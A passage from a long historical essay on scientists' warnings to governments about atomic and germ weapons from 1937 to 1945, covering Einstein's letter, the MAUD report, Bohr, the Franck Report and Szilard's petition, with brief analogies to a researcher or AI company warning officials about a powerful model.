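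Physicists had already approached the Army and the Navy and got nothing, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. This time they went through Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew President Roosevelt and met him on 11 October. Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010), recounts that Roosevelt was at first noncommittal and worried about finding the money, but came round over breakfast the next morning. *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939), dated 19 October, announced a board to investigate.

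The board, called the Uranium Committee, first met two days later. Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired it, and the other members were an Army officer and a Navy officer. On 1 November the committee recommended buying four tons of graphite and, if early experiments went well, fifty tons of uranium oxide. Smyth notes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of 1945, that the committee had specifically mentioned a bomb as a possibility. The first money came in February 1940, when the Army and Navy provided $6,000, half each, for Enrico Fermi's chain-reaction experiments at Columbia University.

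The government then excluded some of the people who had warned it. In June 1940 the committee came under a new research agency run by the engineer Vannevar Bush, who barred foreign-born scientists from membership for security reasons. In an account held by the UC San Diego Library, Szilard recalled that American uranium work stopped for six months because officials worried about funding a project on the advice of recent immigrants. Columbia later got a $40,000 contract and put Szilard on its payroll in November.

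By the summer of 1941 the United States still had no plan to build a bomb. Bush had asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the programme. According to Gosling, the reviewers reported in May that a bomb was certainly not possible before 1945, and in July that they could promise no immediate applications. Officials had acted on Einstein's letter, but two years later the result was a committee, some research contracts and two discouraging reviews.

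### A memorandum with numbers in it

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham, calculated that a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235 would need only about a pound of it. Nobody in the American or German programmes had worked this out. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls told British officials that such a bomb would explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite. They also explained how to separate the uranium and how to keep the bomb safe in two pieces until it was used. They couldn't give a reliable cost, but thought it was "certainly not prohibitive".

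Like Einstein, Frisch and Peierls were afraid of Germany, but they wrote that they had no information that anyone else had had the idea. Germany might already be building the bomb, since all the theory was in print, or perhaps no German had yet seen the connection. They wanted secrecy because of this second possibility, since even a rumour could set a German scientist thinking along the right lines. They also told officials that they could find out more by looking for German purchases of uranium abroad and by locating Klaus Clusius, the Munich professor who had invented what they thought was the best separation method.

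The Frisch-Peierls memorandum is hard to fault as a confidential report, but it also clearly shows how a warning can become a reason to build. Frisch and Peierls doubted that Britain could ever use the bomb, because it would kill so many civilians. But no shelter would protect against it, so they concluded that the best reply to a German bomb was a threat to use a British one. They therefore argued that production should start as soon as possible, even if Britain never intended to attack with the bomb.

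Their professor, Mark Oliphant, passed the memorandum to Henry Tizard, who headed a government committee on the science of air warfare. According to the Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls*, an existing British committee on atomic energy was about to disband when the memorandum arrived, but instead became the MAUD Committee. Frisch and Peierls could not be members because they were refugees, though the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* says the chairman arranged for them to be consultants.

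In July 1941 the MAUD Committee concluded that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Ten kilograms was more than twenty times what Frisch and Peierls had estimated, but still a practical amount. The committee wanted to separate the uranium on a massive scale. Britain could not spare the resources for this while it was fighting for survival, so the report had its biggest effect in the United States.

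### What moved Washington

Einstein usually gets the credit, or the blame, for starting the American atomic programme. The Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) states that the letter led to the establishment of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. CounterPunch's *Einstein’s Atomic Regrets* (2019) likewise says that it triggered a crash programme.

The dates suggest otherwise. Bush received a draft of the MAUD report a few days after the second discouraging American review. Less than three months later, on 9 October 1941, he explained the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move as quickly as possible, but only on research and development. On 6 November another Academy committee confirmed the main conclusions. It estimated that a bomb would need 2 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235 and that separating it would cost $50–100 million. Roosevelt gave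 his approval on 19 January 1942 in a handwritten note, reproduced in the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. The Army took over large-scale production that summer, three years after Einstein signed the letter. The final cost was about $2 billion.

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) tests the popular claim that Einstein's letter started the American bomb programme in *A bomb without Einstein?*. He points out that Roosevelt had already heard about fission, that something like the Uranium Committee might have started anyway, and that by early 1941 the committee had failed to persuade the scientists who ran American research that a bomb was worth trying to build. The push came from the MAUD Committee and from Oliphant, who travelled to the United States to make sure that the Americans had understood its report. Wellerstein also has a good explanation for the myth,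 which is that after the war the government inserted copies of Einstein's letter into many early copies of its official account of the project, because it was harder to object to the bomb if a famous pacifist had thought it necessary.

The letter may still have saved some time, though nobody can say how much. The committee's money helped Fermi and Szilard continue work on their experimental reactor, and in 1941 American chemists found that a reactor could make plutonium, a second material for bombs. Gosling treats Roosevelt's approval in October 1939 as the first of many decisions that led to the Manhattan Project. However, it seems very likely that the bomb would have been built without the letter.

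The MAUD report is much more likely to have changed the pace, but the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 makes its effect harder to judge too. Two months before the attack, Roosevelt had already told Bush to hurry, so the report had an effect of its own. But the decision to build factories came after the attack, and a country at war might have sped up its weapons research anyway.

Einstein had told Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable. The MAUD Committee told Bush how much uranium a bomb would need, how to separate it, and that the bomb could be ready in time to affect the war, and Bush trusted the people who had done the calculations. This is a problem for the researcher with the power-station model, because a vague report is easy to file away, as Einstein's letter nearly was, and a detailed one also shows officials why they might want the model.

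### Flerov notices a silence

Georgy Flerov was a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to a short profile, Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear physics. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and that their results were now secret. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research and build an atomic bomb.

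The physicists had stopped publishing to keep Germany from learning anything, but a reader in the Soviet Union noticed the gap and drew conclusions from it. An AI company that suddenly stops publishing on a subject could similarly give itself away, whatever its report to the government contains.

On 28 September 1942 the Soviet State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume work on uranium and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible. The Wilson Center's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942) gives the text, with a note that a second decree set up a dedicated laboratory in February 1943. The programme was small, and its leader, Kurchatov, had to plead with Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, for more support. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949.

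Soviet intelligence added to the letter's pressure on Stalin, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb geographies*. Soon after the German invasion of June 1941, it reported that Britain and the United States were making massive efforts to build a bomb. Until then, Soviet experts had assumed that no such weapon was possible in the foreseeable future.

An earlier Soviet warning makes the role of intelligence clearer. In February 1941 a physicist argued in the *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* that the state should organise atomic research for military purposes. Two months later, in *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences*, the institute's director, Khlopin (1941), gave a sceptical opinion of proposals by Maslov and his colleagues. The physics had changed very little by the time Flerov wrote, but the Soviet Union now had reason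 to think someone else was building the bomb. As in the laboratory race experiment, the rival's actions seem to have mattered most.

### Why Germany did not build a bomb

Germany discovered fission and was the first country to hear about its military use and to put its army in charge of the work. It was still little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning.

The immediate reason was that the work would take too long. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, Schumann told the uranium scientists that the army had to concentrate on work that would produce results within about nine months. At a conference in Berlin in February 1942, they reported that reactors and bombs were both possible, but not soon. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, heard much the same from them on 4 June and concluded that there would be no atomic bomb in this war. By then the army had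 begun handing the project to a largely civilian research council, which made a reactor its main goal.

Speer was probably right about the cost. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) uses figures from the Manhattan Project to estimate what Germany would have needed. The American uranium separation plants cost about $1.2 billion, which Popp and his colleagues estimate was three times the equivalent cost of Germany's V-2 rocket programme. They consider a German uranium bomb impossible during the war. A few plutonium bombs might just have been feasible if Germany had started an aggressive project by about mid-1940, but it had just defeated France and saw no need for such a project.

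Popp and colleagues think the greatest obstacle to a German bomb was that nobody in Germany had written anything like the Frisch-Peierls memorandum. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the Uranium Club, gave the explosive about half a page in a 42-page report on reactors, and what he described was closer to a reactor blowing up than to a bomb. Without an explanation of how a bomb would work, officials had no basis for spending billions. Harteck and Groth had argued for urgency as strongly as anyone, but like Einstein they offered no calculation, and they got even less from their government than he got from his.

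Historians disagree about why no one did the calculation. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the project, thinks the scientists made as much progress as they could with the people and materials they had. Popp and de Klerk argued in 2023 that the scientists deliberately avoided progress to keep politicians from becoming interested in a bomb. If that were true, the German case would be an example of insiders slowing a race by not sending a second, better report.

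The evidence that Heisenberg and his circle deliberately held back is thin, though. Kant attributes their attitude mainly to a lack of interest in engineering and military problems, and cites the physicist Max von Laue, whom the British interned with them in 1945. Von Laue recalled that the others developed their story of not having wanted the bomb in conversations at table after they heard about Hiroshima, and that he heard no ethical arguments. In the 2026 paper, Popp and colleagues still raise the possibility of deliberate restraint but conclude that we will never know.

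### Racing a rival who wasn't running

In June 1942, the month of Speer's meeting, American officials arranged for the Army to take over the large-scale work on the bomb. The United States was entering the most expensive part of the race as Germany was dropping out.

Gosling writes that the Allies feared a German bomb until 1944, when an American military mission called ALSOS began following the troops through Europe to look for German atomic research. There had been earlier signs that Germany was not rushing to build one. Popp and colleagues count some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays that appeared in German journals during the war, many by people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls went through the German literature for the first few years of the war and found no trace of a crash programme, which he called "reassuring". In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the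 laboratory that designed the American bombs, sent a security officer a German paper that seemed to reveal great ignorance, but warned that it might be a deliberate deception.

Popp and colleagues accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated these papers as proof. They also think the Americans probably never studied them systematically, and that by 1944 the Manhattan Project had too much momentum for anyone to stop it.

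In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl use this history to warn policymakers. They call the American project a mistaken sprint, like the missile build-up of the late 1950s, because able and well-meaning experts believed they were behind a dangerous enemy who was actually making little progress. Hitler had no atomic bomb, so the Manhattan Project was not needed to deter him from using one. The project took 0.4% of American economic output in 1944 and brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner. The Soviet Union also stole secrets from it, without which its own bomb would have taken longer.

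Enmity was about as high as it could be, and the United States raced to build a bomb without knowing how close Germany was to one. Good intelligence about the German programme, which is the kind Belfield and Ruhl recommend gathering on a rival, would have slowed the United States down. None of the letter-writers had any. Einstein had two pieces of circumstantial evidence, and Frisch and Peierls had a list of things for somebody else to check.

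Belfield and Ruhl perhaps make the remedy sound too easy. If American officials had learned of Speer's decision in the summer of 1942, they would still have had to worry that Germany might reverse it. Better intelligence could well have made the project smaller or slower, but Roosevelt is less likely to have cancelled it in the middle of a world war.

### Were they wrong to write?

Einstein later called signing the letter his "one great mistake" (Letters of Note, *Einstein's one great mistake*, 2009). CounterPunch quotes his 1950 book, in which he wrote that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I never would have moved a finger." The Jewish Chronicle's *On this day the Einstein-Szilard letter* reports that he also cited the danger of a German bomb to explain why he had signed.

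Einstein's regret doesn't establish that the letter did harm. If Wellerstein is right, Einstein was blaming himself for something that would have happened at about the same time without him. And in 1950 he said only that he would not have acted if he had known something he could not have known in 1939.

The strongest point in the letter writers' favour is that their fears were reasonable at the time, and Belfield and Ruhl concede it. Given how little anyone knew about the German programme, they write, American scientists were "surely right" to call for the sprint in 1942. The fears of 1939 and 1940 were, if anything, better founded. Fission was a German discovery. Einstein's evidence about uranium sales was sound, since by Popp and de Klerk's account German officials had arranged a ban on exporting uranium compounds in 1939. When Sachs saw Roosevelt that October, the German army had been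 running an atomic research programme for weeks. According to the Nuclear Museum, many refugee scientists thought Germany had a two-year head start. When Frisch and Peierls wrote in early 1940, Germany may still have had time to build a few plutonium bombs, so staying silent would have meant relying on it not to try.

Einstein, Szilard, Frisch and Peierls can reasonably claim to have done their duty by writing. Harteck has a much weaker claim, because he offered the Nazi state a weapon of enormous power, at least partly to get funding. His letter could have done the most damage of them all, and it did little mainly because the recipients lost interest.

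The events that followed the warnings are harder to defend. Frisch and Peierls had asked officials to check whether Germany was building a bomb, and had proposed a British one in response. When the reassuring evidence came in, the work did not slow, and the scientists whose fear of Germany had helped to start it no longer had much say over its direction. Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the first bomb was ready. By that summer Szilard was petitioning the government he had worked to warn about Germany.

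## The atomic scientists' warnings that governments set aside, 1944 to 1945

In 1944 and 1945 several scientists warned the American and British governments about the bomb those governments were building. Unlike Einstein in 1939, they wanted restraint, either in how the United States first used the bomb or in how long it kept the bomb secret from the Soviet Union. They expected an arms race and privately warned the state that was about to start it, so their situation was much closer than Einstein's to that of the researcher with the power-station model.

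### Bohr's proposal to tell the Russians

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist and one of the founders of atomic theory, knew nothing of the Anglo-American atomic bomb project until he escaped from occupied Denmark to England in the autumn of 1943, as he recalled in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). He soon concluded that the Anglo-American lead would be temporary, because any large industrial country would be able to build such weapons before long.

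In a memorandum for Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944, Niels Bohr argued that only "a universal agreement in true confidence" could prevent a competition for the bomb. Countries would have to open their industry and military preparations to each other, which none would normally accept. He therefore wanted Britain and the United States to approach their Soviet ally before the bomb was ready. In March 1945 he added that if they waited until others had begun competing programmes, the offer would look like coercion. At first the governments would only need to ask each other how they would respond if the physics, which everyone knew in outline, worked on a large scale. He was not asking them to hand over designs.

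Churchill saw Bohr on 16 May 1944 and was irritated. Bohr then sent him a letter, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, reminding him that the principles were already common knowledge among physicists. Roosevelt was friendlier. He talked with Bohr at length in August and promised to raise the matter with Churchill.

Roosevelt and Churchill met in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and turned Bohr down in a three-paragraph memorandum, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project.) They rejected the idea of telling the world and wanted the work to remain "of the utmost secrecy". They thought they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration", and agreed to continue their collaboration after the war. They also ordered inquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly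 to the Russians".

A few days later Roosevelt questioned Vannevar Bush about Bohr. Bush recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) that the president was very worried about security and wanted to know whether Bohr was trustworthy. Bush and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, both spoke up for him. The next day, Bush and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, agreed that there was little danger of Bohr being indiscreet, according to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944).

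Bush believed that Bohr wanted Britain and the United States to control the bomb after the war and use that control to keep the peace, which is nearly the opposite of what Bohr had written. Bush actually agreed with most of what Bohr had argued, and he feared that too close a partnership with Britain would spoil relations with Russia. Knebel and Bailey, in *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, report that on 30 September Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, urged Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, to seek international control of atomic weapons to prevent an arms race.

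Bohr's warning may have backfired, since it led Roosevelt and Churchill to put a policy of secrecy in a written memorandum, but the effect was probably small. According to an editors' note in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the memorandum after Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Stimson had to ask the British for one.

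Nobody can know whether Stalin would have accepted Bohr's offer. Bohr wrote that an understanding "could hardly fail to result", which seems much too confident, and later negotiations at the United Nations failed. He kept making his case privately to American statesmen in 1946 and 1948. He gave a public account of his wartime warnings in June 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

### The Franck Report

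In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote a secret report on the bomb's political consequences. James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, chaired the committee, which included Szilard. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware", and said they felt a duty to speak.

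The Franck Report considered how the United States might stay safe without an international agreement. Secrecy would fail because Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts by 1940 and could retrace the American work within a few years. Cornering the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union was so large that it was bound to have some. A bigger arsenal would not be enough because a rival afraid of being outgunned might strike first, and American industry was concentrated in a few large cities.

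The Franck Report of June 1945 predicted that the nuclear arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to get to where the United States already was, and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in August 1949.

The Franck Report's recommendations depended on whether international control was possible. If it was, the report argued, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that an agreement needed, so the United States should instead show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It might still use the bomb on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. But if control looked unlikely, Franck and colleagues thought that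 even a demonstration might be a mistake. The United States would do better to extend its lead in secret and let other countries enter the race reluctantly, without knowing that the "thing does work".

That is a very clear example of the first premise of the argument about warnings, because the most useful thing a rival could learn was that the bomb worked. A public warning in the summer of 1945 would also have been hard to defend, even apart from the Espionage Act notice on the report's cover, because the scientists believed that the news itself would start the race.

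Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, sent the report to Washington with a note objecting that any delay in using the bomb would lengthen the war and cause more deaths. Kirstein (2001), in *False Dissenters*, points out that Compton left out the report's conditions for accepting an attack. George Harrison, Stimson's assistant, then told Stimson that the scientists opposed using the bomb against any enemy country at that time.

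The scientific panel of Stimson's advisory committee, made up of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, did respond to the proposal for a demonstration. Gosling writes that the panel disagreed with the Franck Report and concluded that no technical test would persuade Japan to surrender.

After the war Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, asked the Army to declassify it as part of a campaign for civilian control of atomic energy. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, the censors demanded eight changes, and at least two of the passages they removed were purely political. One was a remark that how the world first learned of nuclear weapons might be fateful. The censors also inked out a sentence about the fear that an unannounced attack would lead other nations to see the United States as something like a new Germany. The *Bulletin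 of the Atomic Scientists* printed the censored version in May 1946, nine months after Hiroshima.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard tried to see Roosevelt in early 1945, but the president died before they could meet. Szilard then approached James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, also without success. In July he wrote a petition to President Truman, and after colleagues criticised the first draft, he wrote a milder one, dated 17 July.

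In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, Szilard wrote, the president should consider the moral responsibilities involved. He also warned that if rival powers possessed such bombs without any control, American cities would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation".

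Seventy people in Chicago, including Szilard, signed the petition, although he usually gave the number as 67. More signed related petitions at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, counts 18 names on one Oak Ridge petition and at least 67, including his own, on another that asked for a demonstration. He puts the total for all three petitions at about 152, while Kirstein's figures add up to 157. The Chicago petition didn't circulate at Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed and assembled, because Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of passing it around.

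Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and he reluctantly agreed. On 19 July he gave the petition to Compton, with the signed copy in an envelope meant only for someone authorised to open the president's mail. Compton sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, one of Groves's deputies. On 25 July Nichols passed it to Groves and recommended forwarding it to the president "with the proper comments", partly because this would help confine the scientists to "proper channels".

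Groves kept the petition for about a week. On 1 August he sent it to Stimson's office, where Harrison put it in a secret file. Kirstein writes that Stimson was back from the Potsdam conference by then, but the Nuclear Museum says he was still in Europe. Truman was still abroad and never saw the petition. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

Groves had also been investigating Szilard. In *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Groves and Lindemann, 1945), Groves asked Frederick Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, about a conversation he had had with Szilard two years earlier, wanting to know whether Szilard had given away secrets. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". Officials later drew up lists that marked each signer of Szilard's petition as "important" or "not important". Gene Dannen, who published the petition online,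 thinks the lists were for retaliation, but Kirstein found no evidence of a purge.

After the bombings, Szilard tried to publish the petition, but the Manhattan Project told him that Groves wanted it classified as secret. When Szilard asked for a written reason, the officer who replied could only guess that readers might think dissent among the scientists had slowed the work. The copy of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) in Szilard's papers is stamped as declassified in July 1957, but Gest gives the date as September 1958. The public didn't learn that the petition had never reached Truman until 1963, when *Look* magazine published Knebel and Bailey's article after a two-year wait for security clearance.

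Szilard later wrote a story in which Russian occupiers try him as a war criminal. *Leo Szilard, war criminal* (2014) recounts that he offers the petition in his defence, and the prosecutor replies that he should have known Groves would never pass it on. This criticism has some merit, since there were other ways to reach Truman. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, disagreed with using the bomb without warning and got an interview with Truman. A letter from O. C. Brewster, an engineer on the project, apparently reached the president too.

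Even so, the petition would probably have changed nothing if it had reached Truman. Kirstein argues that Szilard's position was closer to official policy than most people remember. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, which threatened "prompt and utter destruction" without mentioning an atomic bomb. Japan did not accept the terms, so Truman could arguably have said that he had met Szilard's main condition. Szilard said in 1960 that he hadn't expected the petition to affect events and had wanted the scientists to go on record.

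### What secrecy did and did not achieve

Secrecy kept these warnings from Congress and the American public until after the war, but it was much less effective at keeping information about the bomb from the Soviet Union.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, arrived at Los Alamos in 1944, the year of Bohr's warnings, and passed information about the bomb's design to Soviet intelligence. Theodore Hall, who was 19, sent secrets before Fuchs did, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and spent nine years in prison. The public did not learn about Hall until the mid-1990s, when the US government released decrypted Soviet cables.

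When Roosevelt and Churchill ordered inquiries into whether Bohr might tell the Russians that the project existed, the Russians had already known for years and were learning how to build the bomb from people nobody suspected. In the London Review of Books, the biologist Max Perutz recalled that he and his colleagues had believed Stalin first heard of the bomb from Truman at Potsdam.

Estimates of how much time the spies saved are fairly close together. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites six months to two years for Fuchs alone. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years for all the leaks. In Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), Georgy Flerov, who had written to Stalin in 1942, puts the time saved at one or two years at most. Flerov had an interest in crediting Soviet physicists, as some Soviet intelligence officers had in crediting the spies.

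Without the leaks, the Soviet Union would probably have tested its first bomb between early 1950 and the summer of 1951. In 1946 the CIA predicted a date between 1950 and 1953. Franck and colleagues' forecast of three or four years was therefore accurate partly because of espionage, which they had not considered. Their main point still holds, because perfect secrecy would have delayed the race by perhaps two years without preventing it.

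The leaks also sped up American work on the hydrogen bomb. Four days after Fuchs signed his confession, Truman ordered the work to continue. According to a 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the case may have influenced that order and definitely influenced his second order.

Secrecy did more to stop the scientists from talking to one another. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had joined the project because he feared a German bomb. In an interview quoted in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he explains that he resigned as soon as he learned, towards the end of 1944, that Germany had given up its bomb project long before. Security officers then produced a thick file accusing him of spying (Underwood, 2009), and he was not free to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Kirstein adds that officials threatened to arrest him if he discussed his views, so he told people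 that he wanted to rejoin his family in Europe.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined for the same reason he had. Some would surely have stayed anyway to help end the war with Japan, but they didn't get to hear the argument for leaving from the one scientist who had acted on it.

### Did officials have good reasons?

The officials' best defence is that they had thought about these questions and disagreed with the scientists. They were trying to end a war that had already killed millions. According to Knebel and Bailey, General Marshall, the Army chief of staff, expected 31,000 casualties in the first month of an invasion of Japan, and Stimson feared as many as a million American casualties if Japan fought to the end. A demonstration might fail or impress no one. Stimson later wrote that only a tremendous shock would make the emperor and his advisers surrender.

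The scientists were also divided. At Oak Ridge, a chemist named George Parker circulated a counter-petition for using the bomb without warning. In a July poll of Chicago scientists, 15% wanted the bomb used in whatever way was most effective militarily, and 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Gest's account shows that summaries of the scientists' views depended a good deal on who wrote them. Nichols added the two groups together and reported that 61% favoured using the bomb in a military setting. *U.S. News and World Report* counted the same 46% with those who preferred a demonstration in the United States, and reported that 72% wanted a demonstration first.

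This defence works fairly well for the Franck Report and for Bohr, who had long enough with Roosevelt to make his case, but less well for Szilard. In a memorandum of May 1946 that Gest reproduces, Captain Gordon Arneson gave three reasons for not forwarding Szilard's petition: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and the president was abroad. But the petition was addressed to the president, the one person who could overrule those authorities. Arneson also wrongly described it as a plea not to use the bomb in the war at all.

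It isn't clear that Truman made the decision to use the bomb. He later told an aide that he had considered a demonstration and rejected it. But Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), as described by Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, argues that Truman took no part in the decision. Groves said much the same when he compared Truman to "a little boy on a toboggan". If they are right, Truman had not weighed the question himself when officials withheld the petition from him.

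Officials reject a warning when someone with the power to act on it hears it and decides against it. They suppress it when they keep it from that person or from others. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's proposal, and the Scientific Panel rejected the Franck Report's proposal. Groves and Harrison suppressed Szilard's petition. The categories overlap, because Stimson heard a distorted version of the Franck Report, and censors cut its political content after officials had rejected its advice.

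The difference may not have mattered much to the arms race, since none of these warnings seems to have made either side go faster, and none slowed anyone down. It matters more to the insider, because someone who knows that an official has refused, and why, can answer the objection or try another official. In 1960 Szilard still didn't know whether the petition had reached the president, and told an interviewer that he wouldn't be too surprised if it never had.

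## Scientists' warnings about germ weapons, 1937 to 1943

Biologists were warning governments about weapons in the same years as the physicists. The best known was Frederick Banting, a Canadian doctor who had shared the 1923 Nobel Prize for discovering insulin. On 11 September 1937 he told General Andrew McNaughton, head of Canada's National Research Council, that Germany was prepared to start biological warfare. De Leiva-Hidalgo and de Leiva-Pérez (2022), in *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)*, add that nobody could ever prove this.

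Einstein asked for research into a weapon, and Szilard petitioned for restraint. Banting wanted protection against germ weapons, but he also wanted Canada and Britain to be able to hit back with their own.

### A journalist's warning came first

The fear of German germ warfare had some basis. During the First World War, German agents infected horses and mules that neutral countries were shipping to the Allies with glanders and anthrax. Davison (2005), in *The Role of Scientific Discovery*, calls this the first national biological weapons programme, although the German leadership twice refused to allow germ attacks on people.

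The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of "bacteriological" weapons in war but left countries free to develop them. Carus (2017), in *A Short History of Biological Warfare*, writes that it essentially prohibited only their first use, and France explicitly reserved the right to retaliate in kind. A government could therefore build germ weapons for retaliation without violating the protocol.

In 1934 the British journalist Wickham Steed published a sensational article based on papers he claimed came from the files of the German General Staff. The papers described experiments to test whether harmless bacteria would spread through the ventilation of the London and Paris underground railways. George Merck, who later ran the American germ weapons programme, wrote in *Activities of the United States in the Field of Biological Warfare* that nobody ever proved the papers were genuine.

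Steed's article was a public warning, and two governments acted on it. The French government ran its own experiments in the Paris Metro. In Britain, Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, showed the papers to three eminent scientists, who were cautious about them but agreed that the underground was vulnerable. In November 1936, ten months before Banting first wrote to McNaughton, the British government set up a subcommittee to report on whether germ warfare was practicable and how to counter it.

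### What Banting asked for

Banting pressed McNaughton again in 1938, and McNaughton asked him for a detailed report. Banting's report covered germs that could spread through air, water and insects. He took it to London in the first winter of the war and gave it to Hankey, who was by then a minister. Davison says the report emphasised both defence and a capacity to retaliate. According to de Leiva-Hidalgo and de Leiva-Pérez, Banting wanted to retaliate by attacking Germany's livestock, crops, food and water to cause epidemics and famine.

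Back in Canada he found little support. He eventually persuaded the defence minister to allow limited experiments, and got an initial $50,000 from the Santa Claus Fund. In October 1940 his group ran tests at Balsam Lake in Ontario to prepare for dropping sawdust carrying lethal germs on Germany from the air.

Banting's diary for that week shows how far he had moved since 1937. He wrote that they were past the purely experimental stage and would have the means to "retaliate 100-fold if the Germans used bacterial warfare". He also wrote, "We have to kill 3 or 4 million young huns", without making this conditional on the Germans using germ weapons first. He died in February 1941, when the bomber taking him to Britain crashed in Newfoundland.

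The Canadian programme continued without him. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and Weapons of Mass Destruction* places the programme's anthrax work at Grosse Île, near Quebec City. Canada and Britain jointly funded an experimental station at Suffield, Alberta.

### Porton Down and Gruinard

Hankey urged Winston Churchill to look into germ weapons "so as to put ourselves in a position to retaliate", as The War Zone's *The British Had a Plan to Drop Anthrax-Laced Cattle Feed Over Germany* recounts. Churchill agreed, and a small team under the bacteriologist Paul Fildes began work in 1940 at Porton Down, a secret laboratory in Wiltshire.

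Fildes's team chose anthrax. In 1942 they tested it on 60 sheep on Gruinard, a small island off the Scottish coast. They also developed a cheaper weapon, a cake of cattle feed with anthrax inside, for aircraft to scatter over German pastures. The plan was approved in January 1942, and by 1943 Britain had five million cakes, but it never dropped them. The National Archives dates the War Office file *Cattle cake for biological warfare, anthrax infection, Lancaster and Halifax* to 1941 to 1943. The Lancaster and Halifax were heavy bombers.

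Besides their work on anthrax, government scientists at Porton Down and at Pirbright, in Surrey, experimented with ways of spreading foot-and-mouth disease, dysentery, cholera and typhoid, according to History News Network's *Files reveal Britain's secret biological weapons trials in second world war*.

It is hard to say how much of this was Banting's doing. de Leiva-Hidalgo and de Leiva-Pérez write that the British set up their germ weapons arsenal at Porton Down according to his instructions. That probably gives him too much credit, since Hankey had worked on the subject for five years before receiving Banting's report. But the report reached the right person at the right time, and it recommended what Hankey went on to request.

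### The American committee

American experts were sceptical of germ weapons for most of the 1930s. In 1933 Leon Fox, an Army doctor, judged germ warfare more theoretical than practical because germs were hard to produce in bulk and to store. In 1940 most of the scientists who met at the National Institute of Health to consider the question thought germ weapons were not a significant threat to the United States.

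Officials became more worried in 1941. Merck admits that the evidence of foreign research was "based largely upon rumor", but writes that by then there was enough of it for officials to take the danger very seriously. In October Stimson, the secretary of war, asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the subject. Its committee reported in February 1942 that biological warfare was "distinctly feasible" and that the government should prepare both offensive and defensive measures.

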